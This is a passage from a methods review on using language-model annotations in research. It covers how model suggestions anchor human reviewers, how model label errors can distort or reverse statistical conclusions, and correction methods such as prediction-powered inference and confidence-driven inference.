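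The study had only four experts and four interviews, too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. The increase in kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 across interviews. The study included no crowd workers, and Schroeder and colleagues tested no experts, so any difference between the two studies' results could come from expertise, the task, or both.

Radiology studies offer better comparisons of reviewers with different levels of experience, although the suggestions concern images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), nine radiologists read brain scans with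 and without AI software, which sometimes marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm. The last two columns of the table show how often they rated such a spot as certainly not an aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammogram rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammogram rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Harmless spot dismissed, no AI | Harmless spot dismissed, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
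| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience reduced the influence of wrong suggestions in both experiments, but only the three most experienced readers of brain scans seem to have resisted it completely. Three people are too few to show that specialists in general would. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each drop may reflect help from the right suggestions. The suggestions also helped the least experienced readers of brain scans, who found 69% of the true aneurysms unaided and all of them with the software.

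The main evidence that experts resist being swayed by a language model's suggestions comes from pathology. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists create reference labels for 893 cancer reports by editing a model's draft. The same pathologists labelled 196 of the reports again without the draft. Agreement between the two pathologists, measured by kappa, differed by only 0.015 on average with and without the draft, and Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor them.

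That is reassuring, but it is an indirect test. If the draft had pulled both pathologists towards the same wrong answers, they would probably have agreed more when they saw it. But on a field where they would have agreed anyway, the draft could have moved both of them to a different answer without changing kappa. Comparing how often each pathologist's labels matched the model's with and without the draft would have tested for anchoring directly. The headline figure of 92% uses the edited drafts as the reference, so it would also help to calculate the model's accuracy on the 196 reports against the labels made without the draft.

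Experts may also resist a wrong suggestion in one answer and follow it in the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw incorrect estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the wrong estimate, which a check of the classifications alone would have missed.

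### Labelling before seeing the suggestion

A simple safeguard is to record the person's own label before showing the model's. Duolingo's annotators work this way, and Gao and colleagues cite the experiments by Choi and Schroeder as the reason. Most of the time savings are lost because the person still does the full task, but the team gets independent labels and a second chance to catch omissions.

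Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays and other images first and then saw an AI system's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 for students. At these rates, the feedback improves average accuracy if the AI is right on more than about 26% of images, or 42% for students. Even then, the new errors come from the AI, so they may all be biased in the same direction.

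Teams should therefore keep both labels and ask for a reason whenever someone changes theirs. Radiology residents gave such reasons in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. When they changed a classification, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A change is worth keeping when the AI pointed out something the person had overlooked, but a change made out of trust alone adds no independent evidence.

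### Rival labels and hidden sources

Reviewers in the Double Triangle scheme for French medical directories see two models' conflicting answers next to the original page. Yi argues that this reduces anchoring because there is no single suggestion to accept. This is plausible, but Yi did not test it, and a reviewer may still pick one of the two answers when both are wrong. The scheme's error rate is more trustworthy than the design alone would make it, because two people had transcribed the test page without help from a model.

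Hiding the source of a suggestion seems to have little effect. In the crowd experiment, workers' labels overlapped heavily with GPT-4's whether or not the heading mentioned AI, and workers rated the suggestions about equally helpful either way. How the suggestions were displayed mattered more, since all five workers agreed with GPT-4 most often when its labels were already highlighted. Hiding the source makes more sense when an adjudicator compares a human label with a model's, so that the adjudicator's general opinion of AI doesn't decide the outcome.

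In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, the tutoring study described earlier, the two teachers labelled disputed utterances without seeing the models' labels or the label that had led the researchers to choose each utterance. A team can therefore use a model to decide what experts read without influencing their answers.

### Planting errors

A team can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by inserting wrong suggestions on purpose. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 crowd workers this way, asking them to check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the codebook's rules. Reviewers can also reject correct suggestions. For one table where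 the rules were hard to apply, only 21% of workers accepted the correct suggestion.

Planted errors therefore need to resemble the model's real ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 80 misapply a rule and 20 are slips. At the rates that Beck and colleagues found, about 59 would remain after review. A team that had planted only slips would expect 18 to remain. The team also has to remove the planted errors before anyone uses the data.

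The experiment tested several ways to make reviewers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. Workers sceptical of AI caught more errors. Workers who had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections, which the paper presents as a warning about extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers.

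### Keeping some items free of suggestions

The most informative safeguard is to have reviewers label a random set of items without ever seeing the model's suggestions for them. Suppose reviewers' labels match the model's 90% of the time when they see its suggestions and 75% of the time when they don't. The fair estimate of how well the model matches these reviewers is 75%. The 15-point difference is how much the suggestions changed their labels.

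Some of those 15 points may be improvements, since people reviewing suggestions notice labels they would have left out. To tell improvements from anchoring, the team can also have different people label part of the set with suggestions, so that nobody sees an item twice. An expert then judges the labels that differ, without knowing which group they came from. If the expert usually prefers the labels made with suggestions, the review is helping. If not, reviewers are saving time but copying the model's mistakes.

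## Drawing conclusions from imperfect labels

A model that makes more mistakes in one group than in another can make the groups appear to differ when they don't, as in the earlier example of hateful posts in two languages. It can also reverse a real difference, even when nearly all its labels are right. Suppose the protest study compares small and large towns to see which have more protests, using 5,000 articles about each. Protests appear in 6% of the small-town articles and 5% of the large-town ones, and the model finds 90% of them in both groups. But large towns have more strikes at private firms, which the model counts as protests even though the codebook excludes them. Its false-positive rate is therefore 6% for large towns and 3% for small ones.

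The model labels 8.2% of the small-town articles and 10.2% of the large-town articles as protests. This makes large towns seem to have more protests when they actually have fewer, even though 95% of the labels are correct. The difference is highly significant (p < 0.001).

If the false-positive rate were 4.5% in both groups, the errors would shrink the true 1-point difference to about 0.86 points but could not reverse it. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

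LLM labels can also reverse a conclusion about real texts. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, asked whether news headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" are more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern. They were less likely according to the human labels, but more likely according to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed with people better on these headlines (kappa 0.57) than on the other two kinds of text in the study.

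### How often conclusions change

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of this problem. It repeats 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. Baumann and colleagues used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem, and compared each result with the one from the human reference labels.

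The table shows four of the models. A false positive is a significant difference that the reference labels don't show. The other two errors occur when the reference labels do show a significant difference. The last column is the average of the false-positive rate and the combined rate of the other two errors.

| Model | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
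| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |

Some of these errors are small changes around the significance threshold, such as a p-value that moves from 0.06 to 0.04. False positives were most common near the threshold, at close to 70%, but all types of error were also frequent far from it.

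Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average. *Benchmark Illusion* gives an example from an experiment on students' science essays, where the estimated effect of the teaching method was 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B as annotator and 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B.

Baumann and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion, but their regression explained only 15% of the variation. Whether there was a significant difference to begin with accounted for 57% of the explained variation, the task for 21%, the model's F1 for 8% and the prompt for about 0.1%. Wrong conclusions were less common when F1 was higher, but on one task with an F1 of 0.96, 16% of conclusions were still wrong. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

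Baumann and colleagues found that agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had removed the items on which annotators disagreed. That left many tasks with perfect agreement, so agreement varied too little between tasks to predict much.

A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to their analysis before the model that will do the labelling exists, so that they cannot tune their prompts to its answers.

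### Do newer models solve the problem?

Baumann and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones did better, so the 31% probably overstates the risk with the best models of late 2026. But newer models can still disagree enough to change a conclusion. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compared three frontier models that used the same rubric to judge how exposed occupations are to AI. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. In an analysis of US counties, the estimated effect ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model did the labelling.

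That comparison had no reference labels, so it can't show which model was right or whether the rubric was clear enough for anyone to apply consistently. It does show that the result can depend on which frontier model is used.

Larger datasets can also offset the benefit of better models. Suppose 5% of texts are positive in each of two groups, and a model finds 95% of the positives in each. Its false-positive rate is 1% in one group and 1.5% in the other, so it is almost 99% accurate. With 20,000 texts per group, a researcher would find a statistically significant difference between the groups about half the time, although none exists. Cheap labels make studies of this size much more common.

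### The basic correction

The remedy is to measure the model's error on an audit sample and subtract it. Halterman and Keith set out the calculation for a share of texts, following the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 as prediction-powered inference:

1. Calculate the share of all texts that the model marks as positive.
2. Have experts label a random sample of the texts.
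3. In that sample, subtract the model's share of positives from the experts' share.
4. Add this difference to the share from step 1.

In the earlier example of 10,000 texts, the model marked 9.25% as positive when the true share was 5%. If experts label 500 of these texts at random, they will typically find that the model wrongly marked 4.75% of them as positive and 0.5% as negative. The model's share is therefore too high by 4.75 − 0.5 = 4.25 points, and the corrected estimate is 9.25 − 4.25 = 5%.

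The correction works however biased the model is, because the same bias appears in both the full collection and the random sample. But it assumes the expert labels are right, so it can't correct for an incomplete codebook.

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to each text, which makes it easy to use in a regression. Every text gets an adjusted label:

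adjusted label = *g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

where *g* is the predicted label (the model's own, or one from a small classifier that also uses other information about the text), *Y* is the expert's label, *R* is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text entered the audit sample.

If experts label a random sample of 500 of 10,000 texts, each text's chance of being sampled, π, is 0.05. Suppose the model wrongly marks 20 texts as positive and one of them is in the sample. That text's adjusted label is 1 + (1/0.05) × (0 − 1) = −19, while the other 19 texts keep their wrong label of 1. The 20 labels add up to 0, which is the correct total. An adjusted label of −19 is meaningless for an individual text, so these labels are useful only for averages and regressions.

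Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, a model labelled misinformation with 78% accuracy, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% intervals based on its labels contained the true share less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the intervals contained it 96% of the time.

### When the correction gains precision

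A corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the model. In the example with 10,000 texts, the standard error of the corrected share is

√(variance of the model's labels / 10,000 + variance of the model's errors / 500)

which comes to 1.05 percentage points. The standard error from the 500 expert labels alone is 0.97 points. The model has therefore contributed nothing, because it is wrong on about as many texts (5.25%) as there are positives (5%), and its errors are at least as hard to estimate from a sample as the positives themselves.

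The model helps when its errors vary less than the experts' labels do, which means that it must be accurate relative to how common the label is. Giving its labels less weight also helps:

estimate = experts' share + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

If the weight λ is 1, this is the basic correction, and if it is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the formula for the best one:

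λ = *N* / (*N* + *n*) × Cov(*Y*, *f*) / Var(*f*)

where *f* is the model's label, *N* is the number of texts with only a model label, and *n* is the number with an expert label too.

In the example, the best weight is about 0.46. Suppose the experts mark 6% of their sample as positive, while the model marks 10% of that sample and 9.25% of the full collection as positive. The sample probably contains too many positives, so the estimate drops from 6% to 6 − 0.46 × (10 − 9.25), or about 5.7%.

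The table shows standard errors in percentage points for 10,000 texts, 500 of them with expert labels.

| True share of positives | Model's recall | False-positive rate | Experts alone | Basic correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 2.24 | 1.32 | 1.25 |

In the first row, weighting makes the 500 expert labels as informative as about 820 would be without the model. In the second row, a better model makes them as informative as about 1,950. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a model explaining half of the variation in the experts' labels roughly halves the number of labels needed.

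*PPI++* (2023), which introduced this weighting, shows that in large samples the result is never worse than using the experts' labels alone. In small samples, a team has to estimate λ from few labels, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that adding predictions of uneven quality can make estimates worse. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), another correction method, design-based supervised learning, did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone on one misinformation dataset, at every sample size. The paper found no property of the dataset that would have predicted this.

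A team can gain some precision just by keeping the model's probabilities. Wang and Li find that a correction's efficiency can depend substantially on whether it uses a probability, such as 0.75 for "protest", or only the label.

The team should not use the same labels to train the model and to correct for its errors. If it does, the errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals are too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. Tuning a prompt until it fits the audit labels carries the same risk. If labels are scarce, the team can split them into five parts, train on four and correct with the fifth, then repeat until each part has been used for correction, as Egami and colleagues do.

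Precision depends mainly on the number of expert labels, so a percentage is a poor guide to how many texts experts should label. Camuffo and colleagues suggest 5% to 10% of the collection, but 5% is only 50 texts in a collection of 1,000 and 50,000 in a collection of a million.

### Which items should experts label?

Teams that send doubtful items to experts already have many expert labels, but using only those labels for the basic correction gives a wrong estimate, because the model makes far more mistakes on doubtful texts than on the rest. Suppose experts label the 500 most doubtful of the 10,000 texts and find 150 false positives and 10 misses. The model's share of positives is 28 points too high among these texts, so the basic correction would put the share in the whole collection at 9.25 − 28 = −18.75%, which is impossible.

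Experts can still label doubtful texts more often, as long as every text has a known chance of selection above zero. Each error then counts in inverse proportion to that chance. If experts label a quarter of the doubtful texts, each error they find there counts four times.

Gligorić and colleagues build on this in confidence-driven inference, which works as follows:

1. The model labels every text and states its confidence.
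2. People label a first batch, and a small program learns to predict the model's error from its confidence.
3. Each further text gets a selection probability proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error, and the program learns from the new labels as they come in.
4. The final estimate weights each human label by its selection probability, and chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

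Because of the square root, the selection probabilities differ less than the error rates. If the model is wrong on 32% of doubtful texts and 2% of the others, errors are sixteen times as common among the doubtful texts, but people should label these texts only four times as often. Labelling them more often would leave too few labels for the other texts, where each error found represents many more.

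The table shows results with GPT-4o and 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate was as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. The basic correction uses random sampling and a weight of 1. The last column shows how often 90% intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels contained the true value.

| What the study estimates | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, basic correction | Model-only intervals that were right |
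|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Headlines about global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The two methods differ in both sampling and weight, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra gain comes from using the model's confidence. Some of it probably comes from λ alone, especially in the politeness tasks, where the basic correction made the estimates worse. Sampling by confidence can also give a less precise result than random sampling if the model is confidently wrong, because people will then rarely label the texts that matter most. The implementation that Baumann and colleagues used therefore mixes in 10% random selection.

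### False positives and missed effects

In the study of small and large towns, correcting the labels with an audit of 250 articles from each group would make the estimated difference equal the true one point on average. Its 95% interval would extend about four points either way. The researcher would no longer falsely report that large towns have more protests, but would also miss that they have fewer. Even if experts labelled all 10,000 articles, the interval would extend 0.9 points either way.

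Baumann and colleagues found a trade-off between false positives and missed or reversed effects throughout their tests. When they used model labels alone, or replaced only some of them with human labels without correcting the rest, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out as significant. Confidence-driven inference lowered this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of human and model labels.

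Most surprisingly, 1,000 human labels without any model led to fewer wrong conclusions (about 20%) than any method that used model labels. Baumann and colleagues claim that 100 human annotations outperform 100,000 from language models. Halterman and Keith disagree and recommend combining human and model labels. In their ideal workflow, a researcher spends two weeks on the codebook, a day labelling a random sample and $10 on model labels, then applies the correction.

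The design of the tests partly explains the disagreement. None of the datasets had more than 10,000 texts after sampling, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little information. An accurate model's labels could add much more in a collection of a million texts. Still, the result is a good reason to calculate the estimate from the human labels alone as well. This takes no extra labelling and shows whether the model has helped, which it has only if the corrected interval is narrower.

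The right balance also depends on how the results will be used. Uncorrected labels can be a reasonable way to look for patterns if a corrected analysis of new data will follow, but they are a poor basis for announcing a discovery.

### Bounds for ambiguous items

All these corrections assume that every item has one right label. When some items don't, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the share of positives as a range. The lower bound is the share if every ambiguous item is counted as negative, and the upper bound is the share if they are all counted as positive. If 450 of 10,000 texts are clearly positive and 300 are ambiguous, the range is 4.5% to 7.5%.

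Several models label all 10,000 texts, and their disagreement is a rough guide to which texts are ambiguous. Experts then judge ambiguity in only a random sample, and the basic correction uses their judgments to adjust the models' estimate. When in doubt, experts should call a text ambiguous, because overlooking an ambiguous text makes the range too narrow, while wrongly calling a text ambiguous only makes it wider.

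In a regression, researchers find the lower bound by giving each ambiguous item whichever label lowers the coefficient, and the upper bound by choosing whichever label raises it. Nakamura and colleagues applied this to the United Nations speeches described earlier, to study which countries treat climate change as a security issue. The original study argued that permanent members of the Security Council have an incentive to do so, while small island states may resist. Three reviewers examined 200 of about 4,500 passages and classed 24 as ambiguous. In some of these, it was again unclear whether talk of survival was enough to count as treating climate change as a security issue.

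Using the models' majority labels directly and using design-based supervised learning both gave fairly precise estimates. The bounds were much wider, and choosing different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of a coefficient.

The bounds are an extreme case, however, because a coder would reach them only by reading the same kind of passage one way for some countries and the opposite way for others. A coder who applied a consistent rule about threats to survival would resolve many of these passages in the same direction for every country, which would narrow the range.
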